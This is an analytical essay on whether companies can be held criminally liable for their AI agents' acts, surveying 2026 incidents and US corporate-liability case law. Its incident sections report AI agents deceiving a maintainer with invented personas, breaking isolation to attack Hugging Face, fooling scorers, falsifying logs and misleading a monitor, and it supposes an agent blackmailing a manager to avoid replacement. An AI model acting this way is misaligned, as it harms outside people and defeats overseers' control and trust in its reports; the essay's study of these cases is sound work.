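In July 2026 another AI agent tried to get code past the maintainer of an open-source project, this time malicious code. The deployer was the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

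In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one of the invented people posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When a real user said that the code was malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

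AISI did not tell the agent to deceive anyone, or tell it to leave real people alone. AISI explained that the second instruction had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave well. In some runs, a prompt error also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended task. But agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way, so the error only partly explains the behavior.

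As in the attack on Shambaugh, the agent put pressure on a particular person without being told to, but its method was different from coercion. AISI does not report any threat to the maintainer. The agent tried to make him believe that other people had checked the code, so that he would approve it willingly. If a human had done this, prosecutors would look first at fraud and computer offences.

AISI is unusually candid about what its staff knew. It writes that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also writes that it did not anticipate that an agent would use this access to approach real people. If a company made the same statements after an incident, the prosecution would say that its staff had knowingly accepted a risk, and the defence would reply that it was a different risk from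 the one that came about.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one out-of-bounds action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and the figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in another setting. It is also unclear how far the agent believed that the people were real. Liu and Gold (2026), in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, quote Anthropic's response that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions".

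### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Earlier in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account, based on an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

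OpenAI had given each agent a separate hacking exercise, in which it had to exploit a specified weakness in test software and retrieve a code as proof. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents had permission to install software packages from an internal store. OpenAI meant them to work in complete isolation from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

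They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the software that scored the exercise worked, so that they could fool it into passing them. They knew that attacking an outside company was not part of their assignment. Like the purchasing agent, they used unauthorised means to try to achieve the successful result their deployer had asked for.

The size of the group makes it hard to say which agent was responsible. One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. If the group had been human employees, a prosecutor would look for the ringleader and then for those who knowingly joined in. In this case the ringleader was also an AI agent, and OpenAI had not appointed it to that role.

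The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. A court that relies on an AI agent's logs to determine what its deployer could have seen would need to know whether the agent could have altered them. The counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and lacked a small part of the communications.

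What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack is in dispute. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California has sued the company, alleging that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations. Wijk and colleagues cannot settle them because their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training.

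Other intrusions followed. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that by the end of September, Australia was investigating how an OpenAI agent had read non-public files on an internal government server and written files to it.

### The intrusions by Anthropic's models

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also got into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases at the end of July, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. In all four, Anthropic had asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and had told it that it had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises,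 the machines were connected to the open internet without either company knowing.

Anthropic's models thus had wider permissions than their deployer thought it had granted, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of their isolation. Anthropic had also failed to specify which systems were part of the exercise. A manufacturer could easily make the same kind of mistake by connecting its purchasing agent to a shared mailbox without checking what else the connection let the agent access.

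The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company with the same name as the fictional one, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, from which 15 real systems installed it, and used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database.
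- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 hardly considered the possibility. SecurityWeek reports that 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise and only 1% raised the chance that they belonged to someone else.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

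The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. When it saw clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies shown only the same computer outputs were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the task distorted the model's judgment. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

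The results for the other models are more mixed. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It looked reassuring in July that the research model had stopped, but the model carried on in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic used the word "recklessness" to describe Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model's recklessness does not become the company's. At the time of the attacks, the people at Anthropic did not know that the internet connection existed. The model's own reasoning does look a little like recklessness in the legal sense. Early on it wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, and then it convinced itself that the internet was not real.

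The finding matters more for companies that deployed Mythos 5 after Anthropic reported it, because they could read that the model had ignored signs of real-world harm to finish a task. Their lawyers would answer that Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to hack anything and its normal safeguards are on.

Anthropic's change of mind also shows why reasoning traces should be treated with caution. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what its model believed from what the model wrote. The traces can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and raise no alarm.

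### The false homicide tip

According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the Philadelphia incident began when Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it came across a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description, a claim police called "entirely fabricated" (*Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police*, 2026). Spam filters caught the tip before it reached an investigator. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that apparently no one knew about the tip until Anthropic discovered it on 28 September.

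The tip contained no demand or threat, so it was not coercion. A person who knowingly sent it might have committed an offence of making a false report, but the only people involved had asked for practice tasks on websites. However, they had let a model submit forms on live websites, and some such forms go to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". It is less clear that Claude broke a specific instruction in these cases than in a separate case Anderson describes, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The US State Department said that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic says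 that the cases of this kind that it has found had minimal real-world impact.

### Tests, tasks and prohibitions

The incidents differ in ways that a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would both want to use.

| Incident | Test or ordinary use | How the agent departed from its instructions | Pressure on a particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Ordinary use | Arguably broke a vague rule about manners | Yes, without a clear threat |
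| AISI | Test with intended internet access | Exceeded the task; AISI had not ruled out approaching people | Yes, by deception |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Test in intended isolation | Knowingly exceeded the task | None reported |
| Anthropic's intrusions | Tests with accidental internet access | Attacked real systems, with no stated limits on targets | None reported |
| Philadelphia tip | Automated testing on live websites | Carried out a harmful task of its own invention | No |
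| Separate government forms | Evaluation or internal use | Submitted forms instead of stopping first | No |

Most of the serious harm happened in tests. In the hacking exercises, the deployers had removed safeguards and asked the models to attack something, so a manufacturer could fairly say that these incidents don't show how its purchasing agent would behave. The matplotlib and Philadelphia cases did less damage but are harder to dismiss. In both, someone gave an AI agent an innocent job and the freedom to publish or submit things without approval, which is close to what a business does when it deploys one.

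An express prohibition helps a deployer show that it did not want the act. In the government forms case, the instruction seems to have been simply to stop before pressing a button, and the model went ahead anyway. A deployer who learns of such a failure and merely repeats the instruction has a weaker excuse if it happens again. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, by contrast, gave it one loose rule and permission for everything else. He would struggle to argue that the agent had acted against his instructions, though that would not prove he wanted what it did.

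The public record contains very few cases of actual coercion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, mostly from METR's own tests and from documents that AI companies had published. It grades them by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived, and has no separate measure for threats. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include a confirmed case in which an AI agent in ordinary use threatened someone, without being told to, in order to get something. The attack on Shambaugh is the closest, but it probably does not qualify.

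The true number could be higher. METR warns that companies may have missed severe incidents or not disclosed them. Blackmail is also harder to count than hacking because victims have a reason to stay quiet. A sales manager who is blackmailed over an affair into lowering his prices is unlikely to tell anyone why he did it, and he may never find out that the threat came from software.

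## Court decisions that charge companies with employees' crimes

If a human buyer at the manufacturer had sent the sales manager that email, an American prosecutor could have charged both the buyer and the manufacturer. Under federal law, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The prosecutor would not have to show that any director or manager knew about the email.

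In the example, no employee sent it, so the rule does not apply as it stands. Whether a court might extend the rule to an AI agent depends on why judges adopted it and what they require of the employee.

### The railroad case of 1909

The leading decision is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). For most of 1904 the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to give a Detroit dealer a rate of 18 cents, because the dealer might otherwise have used the water route. The shippers paid the full rate and then claimed back the difference. Such rebates were a crime under the Elkins Act of 1903. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 and the railroad $18,000 on each of six counts, so the railroad's fines came to $108,000.

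The railroad argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the fine punished innocent shareholders, since neither they nor the directors had authorised the rebates or could lawfully have authorised a crime. Blackstone's *Commentaries* had declared that a corporation cannot commit a crime, but the Court called this an "old and exploded doctrine". Civil courts already made companies pay damages for what employees did in the course of their work, even if an employee acted recklessly or against express orders, because the employee was acting for the company's benefit. The Court said it was going "only a step farther" by attributing the managers' "knowledge and purposes" to the railroad and upholding a criminal fine. It also reasoned that laws against rebates had not worked while prosecutors could punish only individuals, since the railroads got the benefit.

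A prosecutor with an AI case could use that practical argument, but the rest of the decision is less helpful. Congress had stated in the Elkins Act that a railroad answers for its agents' acts, so the Court did not have to infer it. The Court also accepted that there are some crimes corporations cannot commit, but did not list them. And it relied on the fact that a corporation "can only act through its agents and officers". That was true in 1909, but a manufacturer can now also act through software that negotiates with suppliers, and the software is neither an officer nor, in the legal sense, an agent.

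### The purchasing agent in Portland

The closest precedent for the purchasing example is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), in which a human purchasing agent threatened a supplier after his manager had told him not to. Despite the case's name, the company that appealed was Western International Hotels, which ran a hotel in Portland, Oregon.

Hotels, restaurants and suppliers in Portland had formed an association to attract conventions to the city. The association asked suppliers to give it 1% of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid and to buy less from those who didn't. Prosecutors treated this agreement as a boycott, which breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute.

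The company's president testified that making purchases depend on contributions was against company policy. The hotel's manager and his assistant testified that the hotel chose suppliers only on price, quality and service, and that they had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The purchasing agent confirmed all this but admitted that he had threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business unless it paid. He attributed the threat to anger and "personal pique" towards the supplier's representative.

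The trial judge told the jury that a company is responsible for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even if they go against its instructions or policies. That scope covered acts on the company's behalf in the agent's general line of work, and it included anything outsiders could reasonably assume the agent had authority to do. The jury convicted the company, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction.

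The court's reasons had a lot to do with profit. Companies usually commit antitrust offences to make money, and they keep the money. In a large, decentralised business, prosecutors struggle to identify the people responsible, and punishing those people does little to deter offences. Owners press managers for profit, and managers press their staff. Staff are then unlikely to take seriously a general instruction to obey the law if obeying it would cost money. The court thought that convicting the company would push its owners and managers to make a "maximum effort" to keep staff within the law.

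That account of human staff closely matches the procurement experiments, in which AI models dropped a rule in their standing instructions when pressure from a manager or a deadline conflicted with it. The manufacturer's position also resembles that of the hotel, which had let its purchasing agent decide alone which suppliers to use. The Ninth Circuit held that the hotel could not escape guilt by giving general instructions unless it enforced them by "means commensurate with the obvious risks". A sentence in a prompt that forbids threats, given to an AI agent that can email anyone without approval, looks much like the instructions that did not clear the hotel.

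But the case concerned a Sherman Act offence, not extortion. The threat in Portland was criminal because the hotels had agreed to act together. Without that agreement, it would have been ordinary bargaining. Extortion also requires specific intent, meaning a deliberate aim to bring about the forbidden result, which the Sherman Act offence did not. The court acknowledged that judges more readily convict companies under statutes without that requirement.

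In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that an employee's act is within the scope of employment only if he means to benefit the company. It did not explain how the purchasing agent, who said he had threatened a supplier out of spite, met that condition. The court may not have needed to, because the company had objected only to what the judge told the jury about disobedience. The jury may not have believed him, or may have thought that he wanted both to punish the supplier's representative and to collect the money. Suppliers also testified that two other former employees had made statements showing a refusal to deal with those who did not pay.

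The Ninth Circuit held that the jury's acquittal of the hotel's manager did not affect the company's liability. A prosecutor does not have to convict or even charge an employee, but there must still be an employee whose conduct and state of mind amount to the crime. That requirement would matter to a manufacturer whose own staff are blameless.

### Acting for the company

A prosecution can fail because the employees did not mean to benefit the company, as happened in the Fifth Circuit's *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962). Employees of Pasotex, a pipeline company owned by Standard, secretly accepted money and goods from an oil producer, Thompson, in return for false receipts. Some receipts credited oil to the wrong wells, which let Thompson evade Texas's production limits, and others were for oil that did not exist. To hide the shortage, a foreman had about 6,000 extra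 barrels a month pumped from wells that Standard operated. Standard was therefore paying Thompson for oil that Standard and its partners already owned. When Pasotex found out, it told the state regulator. Federal prosecutors later charged both companies with knowingly moving illegal oil.

The trial judge found the companies guilty because handling receipts was part of these employees' normal job. The Fifth Circuit reversed the convictions. It pointed out that handling money is a bank teller's normal job too, but nobody would convict the bank of the teller's embezzlement. An employee's act is the company's act only if he means, at least in part, to serve the company, whether or not the company actually gains. The court based this intent requirement on a standard summary of agency law, under which "the state of the servant's mind" is what matters and his outward behaviour is only evidence of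 it.

An employee with mixed motives can still meet the requirement that he act to benefit the company. In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories Inc* (1985), the defendant collected and sold blood plasma. After the Food and Drug Administration closed the company's centre in Richmond, Virginia, for taking too much blood from donors and keeping poor records, the company set up an office to make sure its centres followed the rules. Staff from that office falsified records or told employees to do so. The company argued that the head of the office, Hugo Partucci, was an ambitious man who had done this for his own career. The court replied that his career depended on the company's doing well and staying out of trouble with the regulator, so he was acting at least partly for the company. It explained that the benefit requirement protects a company from liability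 for acts that go against its interests, or that an employee commits solely for himself or someone else.

The Fourth Circuit also relied on its own earlier decision in *Basic Construction*, where two fairly junior employees had rigged bids for road contracts without senior officers' knowledge. The court upheld the company's conviction even though the company produced evidence of a long-standing, well-known and strictly enforced policy against bid rigging. The remark in *Hilton Hotels* about enforcing instructions therefore does not seem to give companies that enforce them a defence.

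### An AI agent in the employee's place

To convict the manufacturer because of a human buyer's email, a prosecutor would have to prove four things about the buyer:

- He was a legal agent of the manufacturer, such as an employee.
- He sent the email within the scope of his work.
- He meant, at least in part, to benefit the manufacturer.
- He had the state of mind that the offence requires.

The scope of the work is the easiest of these to apply to an AI agent. The agent's job was to negotiate prices with suppliers by email, and a supplier who gets an email about prices from the manufacturer's purchasing address would reasonably assume that the sender has authority to discuss them. Courts look at the kind of work and not at whether the company authorised the crime, so it should not matter that the sales manager would not have assumed the manufacturer approved of blackmail. The same could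 be said of most crimes that employees commit. The rule about disobedience applies just as easily. If a manager's two personal warnings did not protect the hotel in Portland from liability, a prohibition in an AI agent's instructions should not protect the manufacturer.

An algorithm fails the other three parts of the test, at least unless a judge is willing to change them. Diamantis (2021), a law professor at the University of Iowa, explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that an algorithm cannot act within the scope of employment because it is not employed, and cannot intend to benefit its owner because it has no mind.

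A court might ignore the AI agent's lack of a mind and ask what goal it was pursuing. The price threat would then easily meet the benefit requirement, since the agent's task was to cut supplier costs and the threat was a way to cut them. The threat to the IT manager would probably fail, because it aimed to undo the manufacturer's own decision, which is the sort of act against the company's interests that the Fourth Circuit described. A prosecutor could argue that the AI agent acted to stay in place so that it could keep saving money, and that its goals were as mixed as Partucci's. But Partucci's false records at least protected his employer from a regulator, while the threat to the IT manager served no goal that the manufacturer still had.

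An AI agent with a grudge is a harder case. Suppose a software company, rather than an anonymous individual, had deployed MJ Rathbun to get code accepted into open-source projects, and the agent had sent Shambaugh a real threat. The company would say the agent was pursuing its own quarrel. The prosecutor would answer that getting code accepted was the agent's job, and that anger did not stop the purchasing agent in Portland from acting for the hotel. Diamantis notes that courts have accepted an intention to benefit the company even when it was only secondary, hypothetical or unsuccessful, so the software company could not rely on winning this argument.

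The mental element is the biggest gap. If a human buyer sends the email to extort a lower price, *New York Central* allows the court to attribute his intention to the manufacturer. The court has no recognised intention to attribute if an AI agent sends it, even if the software is treated as a legal agent.

A prosecutor might instead look for a human employee behind the software, which works if someone designed it to carry out the crime. Diamantis describes a case where competing sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace programmed their pricing algorithms to match each other's prices. The software did nearly all the work of keeping prices up, but the executives had designed it for that purpose, so the Department of Justice could bring ordinary criminal charges. Nobody designed the purchasing agent to make threats. Many programmers contributed to its model, and the threat may have come from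 an interaction between the model, the manufacturer's instructions and the mail archive that no single person could have foreseen.

State law may help even less. The threat to the IT manager best fits general coercion offences such as New Jersey's, and the broad federal rule does not apply to those. Thomas writes in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* that most states prefer a different rule for attributing crimes to companies. One version, in the Model Penal Code, focuses on officials senior enough for their conduct to express the company's values. An AI agent that buys parts would not qualify, since even a human in that job would be too junior.

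### The employed algorithm

Diamantis wants judges to close the gap by extending the rule. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) defines a company as "employing" an algorithm if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. If the algorithm then caused criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable as though the algorithm were a human employee. The algorithm would not become a person with rights and duties. Diamantis compares it to a hand, which people use without anyone thinking of it as a separate agent.

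The law holds companies liable for employees' crimes because companies control what employees do and profit from it, and because a company that may have to pay will train, supervise and discipline its staff better. Diamantis argues that these reasons apply equally to software. He requires both control and benefit, because he considers either one alone too broad. He also thinks the present rule gives companies a bad incentive. A manufacturer that replaces its buyer with an AI agent saves a salary and escapes liability for crimes a human buyer might commit, so it might automate the job even where a person would do it better. *Employed Algorithms* claims that some companies are already automating quickly to limit their liability, though that motive would be hard to prove because companies have many other reasons to automate.

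Diamantis's proposal fits the manufacturer well. The manufacturer set the AI agent's task, chose its permissions, could read its emails and could switch it off at any time. It also stood to gain from every price cut. Under Diamantis's definition, the manufacturer employs the AI agent, and the price threat is the manufacturer's act.

The threat to the IT manager is less simple, because "benefit" now matters in two separate tests. The manufacturer benefits from the AI agent's work in general, which is enough to make the agent "employed". But if the manufacturer is liable only as it would be for a human employee, the prosecutor must also show that this particular threat was meant to benefit the manufacturer. A human buyer who blackmailed the IT manager to save his own job would be acting for himself, so the manufacturer would not be guilty. The same result seems right for an AI agent. Otherwise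 the manufacturer could be guilty of coercing its own manager into keeping software it had decided to drop.

Most deployers rent their AI agent's model from a developer, which usually runs it on its own computers and can change or withdraw it. The nearest human comparison is a worker whom a staffing agency trains and a client directs. In the purchasing example, the manufacturer seems the better candidate for employer, because it alone decided to connect the mailbox and it would have kept the savings. The developer would have earned its usual fee whether or not the supplier gave in. But the definition does not limit an algorithm to one employer, and a developer that ran the agents for its customers and took a share of the savings might well be a second.

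Renting a model also weakens the argument from incentives. Diamantis hopes that liability will make companies design, release, monitor and update their algorithms responsibly. A deployer that rents a model can't redesign or retrain it, but can choose a different one, restrict its permissions and have someone read outgoing emails. These precautions are useful and might have been enough for the purchasing agent, but they don't change the model's tendency to make threats.

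The word "exercises" could also cause trouble. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, hardly supervised his agent. If courts counted only the control that a deployer uses, a company could avoid being treated as its AI agent's employer by failing to supervise it. To prevent this, courts would have to count the control that the deployer could have used, as the Ninth Circuit in effect did when it blamed the hotel for not enforcing its instructions.

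### Intent and precautions

If the manufacturer is liable for the AI agent only as it would be for a human employee, the court must still decide whether the agent intended to extort money. Diamantis acknowledges this. *Algorithms Acting Badly* addresses when an algorithm's act counts as a company's act. For the mental element, it relies on his earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), which proposed inferring a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. That might work if the purchasing agent had threatened a dozen suppliers over several months, but a single email is not a pattern. The proposal in *Algorithms Acting Badly* is therefore much more complete for offences that require no intention than for extortion or blackmail.

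Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a short post for a New York University law journal, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. She agrees that companies should answer for their AI systems but thinks it is a mistake to compare those systems to rogue employees. An AI system does not intend to benefit anyone, and in her view it cannot depart from the company's plans as an employee can, because it is an extension of the company's own design. She would treat it as part of the company and consider it when determining what the company knew. This may suit the firms she has in mind, which build their own closed systems. It fits badly with agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face, which knew that the attack was not part of their assignment, and with a manufacturer that rents a model and designed almost nothing.

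Another objection is that a company's precautions would not affect its guilt. One manufacturer might test its AI agent for months, give it no access to private messages and have a person check a sample of its emails, while another connects its agent to everything and never checks on it. If both agents send the same threat, both companies are equally guilty, as *Basic Construction* shows for human employees. The careful company would expect fewer threats and therefore fewer convictions, so a strict rule can still encourage care. But a conviction also expresses condemnation, and it seems unfair to condemn both companies equally.

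Diamantis reports the usual criticism that respondeat superior punishes companies for wayward employees and drives them to spend too much on compliance. He replies that the rule's breadth is also one of its greatest strengths, because companies are best placed to prevent the harm and a broad rule gives them a strong reason to do so. But in the same article he objects to holding companies strictly liable for algorithms as defective products, because strict liability in criminal law removes any need for culpability. Respondeat superior does not require the company itself to be at fault either. It only attributes an employee's fault to the company, and an AI agent has no fault to attribute. His position is consistent only if his method of inferring a company's state of mind finds real fault in the company. An alternative solution, the failure-to-prevent offence, avoids the problem by letting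 a company defend itself with proof of reasonable precautions.

In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis set out criteria that any vicarious liability rule for algorithms should satisfy, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption. He concluded that most available models fail them.

### Too broad and too narrow

Thomas, who teaches business law at the University of Michigan, thinks the existing rule is both too broad and too narrow. A company is convicted even if its managers tried hard to stop a rogue employee. But because the rule requires one individual to be guilty of the whole offence, the company goes free when the elements of a crime are spread across several people or nobody can separate their contributions. Thomas argues that people often blame the organisation most in these cases, because the wrong came from how it worked rather than from one bad employee.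 He expects machine learning to make the problem worse.

He also thinks the narrowness will be harder to correct. When a rule covers too much, prosecutors can decline to charge a company that did its best, and courts can insist on proof of intent. The legal system has no similar way to extend a rule that covers too little.

The employed algorithm would solve only part of the problem. It would make liability less narrow by giving prosecutors an "individual" in cases where only an AI agent did anything wrong. Some narrowness would remain where many AI agents contribute to a crime, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because a court might not find one "employee" who had committed the whole offence. Liability would also stay just as broad, since the employed algorithm treats the careful and careless manufacturers alike.

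### Answering for someone else's reasons

Some philosophers object to the rule even for human employees. Silver (2023), in *When Should the Master Answer?*, discusses a case very similar to the purchasing example. An employee blackmails a government official over an affair to make him award her firm a contract. Under respondeat superior, the firm is guilty too, because she acted within the scope of her work and arguably to benefit the firm. Silver thinks this is a mistake.

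Silver starts from the view, developed by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, that a criminal trial calls people to answer for what they did by giving their reasons. The employee can explain why she chose blackmail over an honest bid. The firm can't, because it is a separate agent with reasons of its own. It may have a very good idea of why she did it, and may even have created the pressure she was under, but its spokesperson has authority to give only the firm's reasons. Silver concludes that the firm is not answerable for her crime, and so does not deserve punishment for it merely because she worked there. He adds that where a firm has expressly banned the conduct and the employee takes care to hide it, the firm seems to have done all it can to disown it, an argument that would have favored the hotel in Portland.

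The objection could be stronger or weaker for AI agents. One could argue that the manufacturer is even less able to answer for the purchasing agent than for a human buyer, since the agent's reasoning trace may not show the real reason for the threat and there is nobody else to ask. One could also argue that an AI agent has no standpoint of its own, so the only reasons anyone could demand are the manufacturer's. The manufacturer can explain why it gave the agent a mailbox full of private messages and let it write to suppliers unsupervised, but then it is answering for how it deployed the agent, which is a different wrong from blackmail and a less serious one.

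Diamantis's comparison with a hand has the same difficulty. People can normally say why they moved their hands, but the manufacturer cannot say why its AI agent threatened the sales manager. But Diamantis defends the rule mainly on grounds of prevention, and Silver deliberately leaves deterrence aside. Someone who thinks criminal law exists to prevent harm can accept Silver's whole argument about desert and still want the manufacturer convicted.

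### How far judges can go

The last obstacle is that American judges are not supposed to invent crimes. In *Standard Oil*, the prosecution wanted to convict companies of "knowingly" breaking the law through employees who were cheating those companies. The Fifth Circuit refused, quoting the U.S. Supreme Court's warning that judges should not widen a crime by accepting less than the elements Congress wrote into it. A manufacturer would similarly argue that extortion requires an intent to extort, that no person had one, and that only Congress can remove the requirement.

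Diamantis replies that his proposal would not change the definition of any crime. Federal judges developed most of the rules on when an employee's act counts as a company's, and some later added the doctrine that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. They could take another modest step without waiting for Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Central & Hudson River R. Co.* (1909), a separate rebate case decided on the same day as the railroad's appeal, offers him some support. According to its headnote, courts should not enlarge criminal statutes by interpretation but should read them reasonably in light of their purpose.

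The reply is fairly strong on the conduct element. Judges have long decided whose acts count as a company's acts, and the Ninth Circuit relied on the Sherman Act's purpose when its text did not settle the question. The reply is much weaker on intention, which is part of the definition of extortion. Statutory purpose is also less help with extortion. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the Sherman Act was aimed mainly at businesses, whereas the extortion statutes apply to anyone who makes the kind of threat they cover.

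A prosecutor who wants courts to accept the idea of the employed algorithm would therefore do better to start with an AI agent that joined a price cartel, as several did in the vending simulations, than with the purchasing agent's email. In 2021 Diamantis knew of no antitrust case that alleged collusion by algorithms alone. Such a case would avoid the problem of specific intent, but the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that two programs can make an agreement.

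## Court decisions that add up what employees know

The employed algorithm would let prosecutors treat software as the guilty "employee". The collective knowledge doctrine instead treats the company as knowing everything its human staff know between them, even if none of them is guilty. Judges developed it for businesses that divide their work among departments, as companies that deploy AI agents often do. The engineers who test the agent, the technicians who see its alerts and the buyers who hear from suppliers may never share what they know with each other.

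### The bank that did not report

In the early 1980s, American banks had to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. A bank that wilfully failed to do so committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, withdrew large sums from company accounts several times a month. Between May 1983 and July 1984, he 31 times handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the teller gave him more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

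Judge Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, describes what different people at the bank knew:

- A teller, Simona Wong, knew that the bank had to report the withdrawals, because the head teller Patricia Murphy had told her.
- Murphy and the other head teller knew how McDonough took out his money and knew about the bank's reporting duty. An auditor had discussed with them what to do when one customer made several transactions in a day.
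- A project coordinator had sent all branch managers and head tellers a memo in May 1983, saying that they must report transactions that together exceeded $10,000 in one day.
- Other employees found the withdrawals odd. They guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was splitting the sums to avoid a report.

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of their work, and also the sum of what its employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The judge said the jury could find wilfulness if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference" to the duty. To decide whether the bank was indifferent, the jurors were to consider how it had taught its staff the law, checked on them and reacted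 to the information it received.

The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough. It also acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank break the law. The bank's fine was far below the maximum of $500,000 a count, or $15.5 million in all.

On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction allowed the jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed and upheld the convictions. Bownes reasoned that companies split up knowledge and duties, so what a company knows about an operation is the total of the parts. He thought the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because the bank, like all large companies, was divided in this way.

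### Summed knowledge, indifference and wilful blindness

Under the instruction, the jury could add up what employees knew to find that the bank knew about the withdrawals and the reporting rule. That knowledge did not prove that the bank had failed to report on purpose, because a bank can know a rule and still make an honest mistake. To find purpose, the jury also needed either a guilty employee or an indifferent organisation.

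There was evidence of both. Wong testified that Murphy had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". On 7 August 1984, the bank learned that the authorities were investigating the withdrawals and that it should have been reporting them. It still had time to report the last withdrawal, made on 31 July, but did not.

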